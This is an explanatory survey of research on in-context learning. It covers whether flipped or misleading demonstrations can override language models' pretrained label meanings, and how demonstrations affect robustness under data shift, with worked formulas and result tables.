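Some researchers flip only the labels in the demonstrations and score the model against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations gets a low score. Others also flip the test labels, which gives the same model a high score. The table shows both scores for a hypothetical model that labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly when its demonstrations are correct.

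| Response to flipped demonstrations | Score against true labels | Score against flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 90% | 10% |
| Follows them on half of the reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Follows them on every review | 10% | 90% |
| Ignores them, but answers half of the reviews with some other word | 45% | 5% |

With two labels, the scores add up to 100% as long as the model always gives an allowed label. The model in the last row doesn't, and its score against the true labels is below 50% even though it never followed a flipped label. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes gave answers that weren't allowed labels. When asked whether two questions were duplicates, for example, a model might try to answer one of them.

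A model that scores near 50% may be following the demonstrations half of the time or guessing, and a model that can't do the task at all would also have scored 50% with correct labels. A score clearly below 50% is good evidence of override, provided that the model did well with correct demonstrations and nearly always gave an allowed label. The score needs to be clearly below 50% because the test sets are often small. On 100 test cases, guessing produces a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

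### Falling below chance

Wei and colleagues used six two-label tasks, with 32 demonstrations in each prompt, 16 per label. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and scored the answers against the true labels. Flipping half of the labels is the same as using random labels.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt to 22.5% with all labels flipped. If it had followed every flipped label, it would have scored 9.7%. It followed the flipped labels on about 84% of test cases (*f* in *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = 22.5%, where *a* = 90.3%). This is a rough estimate because the scores are averages over several tasks. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of smaller models changed little and often stayed at or above 50% even with all labels flipped.

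The accuracy of all the GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, fell to about chance but not below it. Wei and colleagues conclude that flipped labels can remove these models' priors but not override them. That conclusion is shaky for davinci on duplicate-question recognition and natural language inference, because its accuracy on those two tasks was already about chance with correct labels, so flipped labels had no above-chance accuracy to remove.

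Learning a mapping was easier for models than overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues scored the flipped-label answers against flipped test labels and compared them with the results for "foo" and "bar". Models almost always did better with "foo" and "bar", and the difference was largest for medium-sized models, reaching 74 points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model can evidently connect new words with praise and complaint, but it mostly keeps the usual meaning of "positive" when the demonstrations contradict it.

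The exception was the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where flipped labels reduced accuracy in every model of every family, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps models have weaker prior associations with the words "subjective" and "objective" than with "positive" and "negative", so a small amount of contrary evidence is enough to override them.

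Wei and colleagues name code-davinci-002, which had small robustness gaps in the tests by Si and colleagues, among the large models that learn how inputs map to labels, so it is hard to argue that this model is robust because it can't use the labels in its prompt. It may still make little use of them when they are correct. In an ordinary prompt the demonstrations agree with the prior, and a flipped-label test doesn't show which of the two the model relies on there.

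### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Wei and colleagues ran the same test on the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM. None of its three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion weights, fell below chance even with every label flipped, and on every dataset each stayed closer to the true labels than the same-size PaLM. On average, Flan-PaLM learned arbitrary labels better than PaLM did, so it had not lost the general ability to use demonstrations. Instruction tuning had strengthened the prior more than it had strengthened learning from the prompt. One likely reason is that its training tasks use labels with their ordinary meanings, so a model can do them without inferring from demonstrations what "positive" means.

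Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI also trained to follow instructions, fell further below chance than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3, because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference.

Some of the same researchers then tried to undo the effect in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Nothing else in the prompt revealed the task, so the model had to infer it from how the inputs and labels were paired. The training data contained no flipped labels.

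The override test used new tasks with two labels and four demonstrations per label. The test labels were flipped as well, so a score above 50% would indicate override. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below 50% because they kept to their priors. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for 62 billion and 34.0 for 540 billion, but the averages were still not significantly better than guessing. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on only some datasets, including the task of telling subjective from objective sentences, which even small models had flipped in the earlier study. On average they did as well as plain PaLM or better, so symbol tuning roughly restored the ability to follow flipped labels that the models had lost through instruction tuning.

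Weakening the prior can also hurt performance on ordinary prompts with meaningful labels. On these prompts, the smallest model lost 6.3 points when the prompt included instructions and 7.3 when it didn't, while the larger models gained between 0.8 and 4.2 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may have overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge.

### Learning the flip but remaining unsure

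Kossen and colleagues tested flipped labels on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using from one demonstration up to as many as the models' input limits allowed. The models learned the flipped mapping to some extent, and their accuracy against the flipped labels rose significantly above guessing.

The researchers also measured how certain the models were, which accuracy doesn't show. A model that gives "negative" a probability of 95% and one that gives it 70% both answer "negative". The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

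$$H = -\sum_{y \in C} p(y) \log p(y)$$

which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, using natural logarithms. With flipped labels, entropy stayed higher than with correct ones, and it levelled off instead of continuing to fall. The table shows how much higher it was for Llama 2 at the largest number of demonstrations. News topics have four labels, so there the researchers could not simply swap two.

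| Model | Film reviews | Financial news | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

With flipped labels, the largest model came much closer to its usual certainty than the smaller models did on film reviews, but no closer on financial news. On hate speech and news topics, bigger models fell further short of their usual certainty. Greater size therefore did not reliably make flipped labels as easy to learn as correct ones.

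Kossen and colleagues conclude that what a model learned about labels in pretraining has an effect that demonstrations cannot overcome. The data don't fully support this, because the prompts ended at the models' input limits, and a longer prompt might have changed the outcome. But the levelling-off does conflict with the Bayesian calculation, in which each additional flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the flipped reading until no doubt is left.

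Another experiment conflicts more directly with the Bayesian calculation, in which eight flipped and eight correct demonstrations cancel out in any order. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of each, with the correct ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two kinds alternating. Answers differed significantly between these arrangements on almost all tasks. The models leaned towards the flipped labels when the flipped demonstrations came last, and towards the usual meaning when the correct ones did.

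### Telling the model about the flip

If demonstrations alone leave a model unsure, a direct statement that the labels are reversed might help. When Kossen and colleagues added such statements to their prompts, the answers improved when there were few demonstrations, but the benefit disappeared as the prompt grew. No wording they tried removed the gap.

Stating that the labels are flipped can help even a model fine-tuned on flipped labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) flipped the answers of Navigate, a task in which the model decides whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. They fine-tuned models either on single questions with answers or on whole prompts with demonstrations. With both methods, accuracy was significantly higher when the prompts also stated, in training and in testing, that "yes"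 meant "no" and vice versa, so the training examples alone had not fully established the flip. Because the models were fine-tuned, the experiment doesn't measure what demonstrations can do on their own, but it suggests that pretrained meanings also slow down learning during fine-tuning.

### An override rate that is always zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) makes the strongest claim against override, concluding that a few examples in the prompt cannot override the meanings of labels in models with 1 to 12 billion weights. He tested eight openly available models of this size on eight classification tasks and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

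The rate is zero because of how he defines it. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to the input *x*, let *y*\*(*x*) be the true label, and let φ be the function that flips it. Then

$$\text{override rate} = P\big[\,f(x) = y^*(x) \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\,\big]$$

To count as an override, an answer would have to match both the true label and the flipped one, which for a favourable review are "positive" and "negative". No answer can do this, because φ changes every label. The rate would be zero whether a model followed every flipped label, ignored them all or answered at random, so the zeros contain no information about the models.

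The accuracy figures in the same study are informative. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an accuracy of 90.4% on film reviews without demonstrations. With eight flipped demonstrations, it matched the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped one 52.6%. That is about chance, so the flipped labels had cancelled the prior without clearly overriding it. The table gives the results for all eight models on film reviews, scored against the true labels. The last column is an estimate of how often each model followed the flipped labels, calculated by solving the earlier formula for *f*:

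$$f = \frac{a - \text{score}}{2a - 1}$$

Here *a* is accuracy with eight correct demonstrations, and the score is accuracy with eight flipped ones.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | Flipped labels followed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 53% |
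| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 91.8 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 90.7 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 11% |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 37.4% accuracy on one set of film reviews and 41.1% on another. By the usual standard, these results show some override, although the study reports none. The instruction-tuned version, with the same size and pretraining, was closer to the true labels on both sets and on six of the eight tasks overall. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found for Flan-PaLM.

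Krishna Kumar used at most eight flipped demonstrations, a quarter of the number in the prompts of Wei and colleagues, and accuracy was still dropping steeply for several models at that point. The base Llama model lost 29 points between four and eight demonstrations. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which restates the usual meaning of the labels before the demonstrations contradict it. Both the small number of demonstrations and the instruction make override less likely.

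His more general claim, that flipped demonstrations disturb a model without teaching it the new mapping, has better support on tasks with more than two labels. In a news-topic task with four labels, he replaced each label with the next one. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.6% with correct demonstrations to 43.9% with shifted ones, but the model gave the shifted label only 20.8% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. About 35% of its answers matched neither mapping. The eight demonstrations included only two examples per topic on average, so this may be a limit of the prompt as much as of the model.

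A score below 50% with flipped labels doesn't always mean that a model overrode a sound prior. On hate speech, three of the models, including Gemma 3 1B, the smallest, scored between 34% and 37% with flipped labels. But all three had scored between 30% and 41% with no demonstrations, which suggests that they were strongly biased towards one of the two answers from the start.

### Flipped labels in very small models

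Wang, Tse and Zhu tested their seven small models, including the state-space ones, with flipped labels. They consistently replaced each correct answer with one of the incorrect options in both the demonstrations and the test cases. All seven models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the researchers conclude that all of them can learn new associations from the prompt. Transformers gained the most as the number of demonstrations increased.

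Flipped demonstrations can improve accuracy without overriding the prior, because accuracy on flipped labels starts so low. Suppose a model labels 70% of reviews correctly without demonstrations. If the test labels are flipped, its accuracy starts at 30%. Flipped demonstrations that raise it to 45% produce a gain of 15 points, but the model still gives the usual answer more often than the flipped one. The low start may also explain why two of the models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones, where they had more room to improve.

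These results are evidence against the view that models this small ignore how inputs are paired with labels. A model that ignored the pairing would give the same answers whether the labels in its prompt were correct or flipped, but Wang, Tse and Zhu had already found that the accuracy of all seven models varied with the share of correct labels.

### Does size decide it?

Wei and colleagues describe override as an ability that emerges as models grow. Their results roughly support this within a family of similar models, most clearly for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, but size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Llama 3.1 8B fell clearly below chance, but Davinci, with about 22 times as many weights, did not, and neither did the largest Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion. The largest of the eight models in Krishna Kumar's table ranks sixth in how often it followed the flipped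 labels.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim, writing that their results support neither the statement that small models leave their predictions unchanged nor the statement that large ones override what they learned in pretraining. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Kossen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the allowed labels, while Wei and colleagues let models answer in any words. Wei and colleagues also set an easier standard for success, accuracy below 50%, whereas Kossen and colleagues asked whether a model eventually became as certain of the flipped mapping as of the usual one. Text-davinci-002 clearly meets the easier standard but was never tested against the harder one.

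The evidence suggests that larger models tend to follow flipped labels more readily than smaller ones with similar training, but instruction tuning, the number of demonstrations and the task can each matter more than size. These experiments cover the number of demonstrations least well. Krishna Kumar tested at most eight, Wei and colleagues at most 32, and Kossen and colleagues only as many as fit within the input limits of 2023 models, which are far lower than those of current models. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of 2026.

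### A theory of why larger models react more

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of model size. They study a very simple model that must infer a linear rule from demonstrations. Each input is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them, with weights that change from task to task. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The model's size is the number of directions *r* that it can use.

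They prove that the best model of a given size keeps the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. To connect this with language, they compare the directions it keeps to informative words such as "positive" and "negative", and the rest to words such as "even" and "just". After pretraining on long prompts, the model's expected squared error on a new prompt with *M* demonstrations is approximately

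$$U + \frac{1}{M}\Big[(r+1)\,S + r\,U + r\,\sigma^2\Big]$$

where *S* is the part of the task that lies in the directions the model uses, *U* is the part that lies in the others, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the demonstration labels. A larger model misses less, so *U* shrinks. But it also picks up label noise from more directions, so the last term grows. If a model with *r* directions already captures everything relevant to the task, a larger one with *r*′ directions has an additional error of about

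$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2)$$

For example, suppose *S* is 1 and two models, one with 2 directions and one with 10, each see 16 demonstrations. The larger model's additional error is 0.5 with clean labels and 1.0 when σ² is 1. With 160 demonstrations, both figures fall to a tenth of that. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a more complex model that classifies inputs by combinations of two features. If 4 of 256 features matter, a model just large enough to cover those 4 picks up a third as much noise as one that covers all 256.

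The theory explains sensitivity to noisy labels, which is different from overriding the prior. Labels that are all flipped contain no noise, since they follow a consistent rule. In the linear setting, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstration labels, so reversing all of them exactly reverses the prediction, and the model always follows the flipped labels. In the more complex setting, the best model's components come in pairs with opposite signs, and reversing every label leaves its answer unchanged, so it always keeps to the rule it learned in pretraining. Both results hold at every model size, so the theory doesn't explain why larger language models override their priors more readily.

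Shi and colleagues also ran flipped-label tests on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using five tasks and 16 demonstrations. Larger models did better with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. The pattern was similar or stronger in the versions without instruction tuning. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to a film review and measured how strongly the model's attention linked the label to each part. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both. This suggests that the larger model uses more of its prompt, which helps when the extra text is informative and hurts when it is misleading.

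### Images that contradict what a model expects

Priors also cover facts about the world, such as how many legs a peacock has. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models that take both images and text. When they showed a model a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs and asked how many legs it could see, the model often answered "two". Their demonstrations were other pictures, such as one of a dog with five legs, paired with correct answers. This is therefore not a flipped-label test, but the demonstrations still had to counteract a strong expectation.

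The researchers compared realistic images, where the usual answer is right, with edited ones, where it is wrong. If demonstrations only taught the format of the answer, accuracy should improve equally on both. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on realistic ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on realistic ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on edited images for each task and four model sizes.

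| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour of an animal | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The small models gained less on both edited and realistic images. Wang, Wu and colleagues think the small models used the demonstrations mostly to learn the answer format. This fits the finding that shuffling the demonstration labels made little difference to their answers. The contrast between edited and realistic images is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the large models were already close to perfect on realistic images and had little room to improve. But on the leg-counting task, demonstrations that taught the models to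 rely on the picture lowered accuracy on realistic images, where the models' expectations had been right, by 7.0 points for the 32B model and 6.3 for the 235B model.

Other model families with roughly 30 billion weights also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on realistic and edited images combined. But the demonstrations did not teach these models to count legs. The researchers describe a model as having several ways of answering, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture, and they found that demonstrations help little when the visual skill is weak or absent. So when demonstrations overrode a model's pretrained knowledge in this experiment, the model was relying on a skill it had also learned in pretraining.

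## What demonstrations change when the data shift

If the robustness of prompted models comes from pretraining, a zero-shot prompt should lose about as little accuracy under shift as a few-shot one, because both use the same weights. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) notes that a zero-shot model cannot pick up patterns specific to the source data, since it sees no labelled examples from that data. A model that uses its demonstrations should pick up some of these patterns and do worse when they don't hold in the test data.

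### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the same tests

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of prompt on five tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference, finding names in text, and question answering. Each task had one familiar dataset and three shifted ones. The few-shot prompts used correctly labelled demonstrations from the familiar dataset. The table shows average scores for the five familiar datasets and for the 15 shifted ones, with gaps calculated from the unrounded averages.

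| Model | Demonstrations | Familiar | Shifted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned models | (full training set) | 88.4 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | None | 69.9 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| | From the familiar dataset | 73.0 | 60.9 | 12.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 69.7 | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| | From the familiar dataset | 67.8 | 58.2 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | None | 47.1 | 37.1 | 10.1 |
| | From the familiar dataset | 56.4 | 34.6 | 21.8 |

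Without demonstrations, the gaps were already 21 to 25 points smaller than for the fine-tuned models. This fits the pretraining explanation, although much of the difference comes from lower scores on familiar data. Adding demonstrations raised the two OpenAI models' scores on shifted data by 4.9 and 1.6 points, so the demonstrations gave those models some benefit that carried over to other data.

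With demonstrations, LLaMA 7B gained nine points on familiar data and lost two and a half on shifted data, which more than doubled the gap between the two. The clearest case is toxic comment detection, where demonstrations raised its accuracy from 67.7% to 89.7% on the familiar dataset and lowered it from 43.7% to 20.2% on a set of adversarial comments. Without demonstrations, T0-3B scored 10.6% and 80.9% on the same two datasets. On each dataset, T0-3B's score and LLaMA's score with demonstrations add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA called nearly every comment harmless. If so, the demonstrations mainly taught LLaMA to favour the answer that is more common in the familiar dataset.

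Yuan and colleagues warn that some of the "shifted" datasets may have been in the models' pretraining text. They consider a shift certain only when the test data were published after the model's training data ends.

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, tested six families of open models on several classification tasks. The demonstrations differed from the test data in domain or dialect, or the test inputs were adversarial. Accuracy was significantly lower than when the demonstrations matched the test data, and it fell further as they added more demonstrations. They call accuracy "inversely proportional" to the number of demonstrations, but presumably mean only that it declined, since strict inverse proportionality would halve accuracy each time the number doubled. Zero-shot prompts that described the target data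 in words performed as well as few-shot prompts with matching demonstrations.

That last result is good evidence that pretraining had already equipped these models for the shifted data, because a description contains no labelled examples to learn from. But the models also use their demonstrations, since they get worse as the prompt fills up with mismatched ones. The result also suggests that pretrained knowledge may not work equally well everywhere, because the model may need to know what kind of data it is dealing with. A line such as "These are customers' reviews of kettles" might be enough for the sentiment prompt.

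### Demonstrations from the target data

Yuan and colleagues also replaced the source demonstrations with ones from the shifted data, on the ten datasets where this was possible. Text-davinci-003 averaged 57.4 with no demonstrations, 61.4 with source demonstrations and 60.4 with demonstrations from the shifted data. In the same order, the averages were 57.1, 58.6 and 59.7 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and 34.1, 37.1 and 37.1 for LLaMA 7B. Adding demonstrations helped more than matching them to the shifted data. The main exception was question answering, where gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 50.4 to 56.6 on news articles when its demonstrations came from the same dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest that matching examples conveyed the length and style of the questions more precisely.

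Si and colleagues found no benefit from target demonstrations on MRQA, and little benefit when code-davinci-002 had to answer trivia questions without a passage. The model answered 73.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly with demonstrations from the same dataset and 73.0% with demonstrations from Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the figures were 29.8% and 27.7%.

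Source demonstrations do worse when the set of answers changes. In *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (2023), ChatGPT sorted bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted, using categories that did not appear in the source demonstrations. Demonstrations of the new categories helped, but demonstrations of the old ones interfered. A fine-tuned model benefited from training on the old categories, which reverses the usual advantage of prompting. This result makes sense if demonstrations mostly convey the label space, because the source demonstrations conveyed the wrong one.

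Demonstrations can also be in a different language from the test question. *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports accuracy in this setting with randomly chosen demonstrations. With Spanish questions, accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 93.8% across five demonstration languages. With Japanese questions, it ranged from 27.8% with English demonstrations to 49.0% with German ones. The paper attributes such differences to linguistic similarity, but its results for English questions don't fit that explanation well. Japanese demonstrations gave 76.8%, almost as much as German ones (77.4%), while Spanish ones gave 42.8%.

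*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) found that adding more demonstrations from other domains did not reliably improve accuracy either, and that whether they helped at all depended strongly on the target task.

### Eight demonstrations that change almost every answer

The source of the demonstrations barely affected code-davinci-002 on MRQA, but demonstrations had a large effect when Si and colleagues tested it for social stereotypes with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous. In an invented example, "A pensioner and a student were in the library. Who couldn't log in to the computer?", the right choice is "Cannot be determined". The other half include the missing fact, for example that the student had forgotten his password.

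The table shows accuracy on both kinds of question with different sets of eight demonstrations. The stereotype score for the ambiguous questions is 0 if the answers that name a person match the stereotype as often as they contradict it, and 100 if they always match it.

| Demonstrations | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced mix | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
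| Ambiguous, answered "Cannot be determined" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous, answered with the stereotype | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, answered against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |

Eight demonstrations with stereotyped answers reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions from 60.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy could not have fallen this much if the model had ignored the demonstrations or used them only to recognize a question-answering task.

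Si and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the bias in its demonstrations, but the last row contradicts this. Demonstrations that consistently went against the stereotype should have produced a negative score, and they produced almost the same positive one. In the last two prompts, every answer names a person, and the model evidently learned from this never to answer "Cannot be determined". With either prompt, it chose the stereotyped person in roughly 62% of cases, so its choice between the two people evidently came from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

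An instruction could undo the effect of the stereotyped demonstrations. The researchers kept the demonstrations but told the model in every test question to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when information was missing. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, but accuracy on clear questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5%.

The third row matters most for robustness because all eight of its demonstrations were correct. The model was almost perfect on questions like those in the prompt but scored 13.2% on clear ones, 87 points lower. With no demonstrations, it scored 43.2% on the same clear questions.

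### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, studied this kind of damage systematically. They gave models 32 film-review demonstrations, some of which they had edited to change the sentiment and relabelled to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled "negative". The test reviews were ordinary, and the prompt stated that the task was sentiment analysis. The table shows accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, for two of the smaller models.

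| Edited demonstrations (of 32) | 0 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 94.7 | 88.2 | 72.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 66.0 |

Replacing half of the demonstrations lowered the score by less than two points, but replacing all of them brought Llama 2 7B close to chance. Position also mattered. Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the 28 edited demonstrations came right before the test review and 72.9% when they were scattered at random.

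Qiu and colleagues think a prompt full of negated sentences leads the model to treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews too. To check that the edits hadn't just obscured the task, they replaced the demonstration texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", which caused only mild losses. As with random labels, uninformative demonstrations do little damage to a model with a good prior, but consistently misleading ones can do a lot of harm.

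Larger models in the same families were much more stable, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were barely affected. This is hard to interpret because accuracy would be the same whether a large model ignored the demonstrations or used them to infer that the sentiment rule covers both negated and ordinary reviews.

The researchers' tests on logic puzzles help a little, because there demonstrations add more. Each prompt contained eight solved puzzles with written-out reasoning. In the altered version, the puzzles had extra irrelevant facts and their premises were in a different order, but the solutions were still valid. These are the results for the hardest puzzles:

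| Model | No demonstrations | Ordinary | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Demonstrations raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 17 points, and about two thirds of that gain remained when the demonstrations no longer matched the test data. Qwen2.5 72B kept about three quarters of its gain. Zero-shot ability alone therefore can't explain either model's accuracy on this task. For two of the three newest models, even the ordinary demonstrations slightly lowered accuracy.

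Adding explanations to demonstrations can also improve accuracy under shift. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave GPT-4o eight demonstrations from QQP, a dataset of question pairs. It scored 83.7% on QQP and 65.2% on PAWS, which contains misleadingly similar sentences. When they added explanations to each demonstration arguing for every possible label, not just the correct one, accuracy rose to 70.9% on PAWS but fell to 78.9% on QQP. The explanations also prompt the model to write out arguments before it answers, so the gain may come more from that extra reasoning than from anything in the examples. The comparison did not include a zero-shot prompt.

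### The demonstration shortcut

A model's prior can itself make it sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, using GPT-J to classify news stories into four topics. Their four prompts had the same labels in the same order, with each label appearing equally often, but the stories in each prompt leaned towards one theme. In the business-themed prompt, for instance, a sports story was about Manchester United's television revenue. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to each topic on a balanced set of test stories.

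| Theme of the demonstrations | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 20 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| Sports | 22 | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| World news | 26 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Technology | 17 | 25 | 27 | 28 |

Each theme pulled the answers towards its own topic, although nothing in the labels justified this. Jang and colleagues call this the demonstration shortcut. The model relies on its pretrained understanding of the demonstration texts, and too little on how the prompt pairs them with labels. Here, reliance on pretraining makes the choice of examples matter, whereas the original argument treats it as protection against a poor choice.

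Their remedy is to estimate the pull and divide it out. For each of the *K* demonstrations, the model predicts a label from the other *K* − 1, and averaging these predictions gives the pull towards each label. In simplified form, the corrected answer is

$$\arg\max_{y}\; \frac{P(y \mid x, D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y \mid x_i, D \setminus i)}$$

where *D* ∖ *i* means the prompt without demonstration *i*. The full method also averages in predictions for the same texts with their words scrambled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story about video games gets 40% for business and 30% for technology, and that the pulls are 34% and 19%. The ratios are 1.18 and 1.58, so the answer changes from business to technology.

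Across 27 datasets with eight demonstrations each, this raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with arbitrary ones. Some of the model's failure to learn arbitrary labels therefore came from a bias that can be removed. The demonstrations and test inputs came from the same datasets, so the gains don't directly measure robustness to data shift.

Demonstrations can introduce new associations as well as pretrained ones. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, report that models learn from demonstrations to associate a text's length with its label, and that demonstrations can also remove such a bias. A learned link between length and label would fail on test data with different lengths.

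### How much the question settles by itself

Code-davinci-002 was almost indifferent to the source of its demonstrations on MRQA and almost completely governed by them on BBQ. One way to reconcile these results is to treat the answer as a sum of evidence. For two possible answers A and B,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e(x) + d$$

where *e*(*x*) is what the model gets from the test question and its own knowledge, and *d* is the push from the demonstrations. Real models need not add evidence so neatly, but the formula shows why the same push can have very different effects. If *e* is 4, the model gives A a probability of 98%, and a push of −2 lowers this only to 88%. If *e* is 0.5, the same push takes A from 62% to 18% and changes the answer.

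In MRQA, the passage contains the answer, so *e* is large. An ambiguous BBQ question specifies less, and the demonstrations determine the rest, including whether declining to answer is acceptable.

Another experiment by Si and colleagues tests this more directly, because it includes questions of both kinds. In WinoBias, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Some sentences require knowledge of the world, such as the invented example "The surgeon thanked the nurse because she had been helpful". In others, grammar settles the answer, as in the invented "The surgeon met the nurse and thanked her". On sentences of the first kind that went against gender stereotypes, accuracy was 42.4% after 16 similar demonstrations that fitted the stereotypes and 80.8% after 16 that contradicted them. On the second kind, with demonstrations of that kind, the same contrast made almost no difference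 (98.7% and 99.5%).

The model sometimes lost accuracy even on sentences with clear grammar. After 16 stereotype-breaking demonstrations of the first kind, accuracy on these sentences dropped to 57.4% when they fitted the stereotype and 51.1% when they didn't. A rule such as "choose the less stereotypical person" can't explain this, because it would have given high accuracy on the sentences that didn't fit the stereotype.

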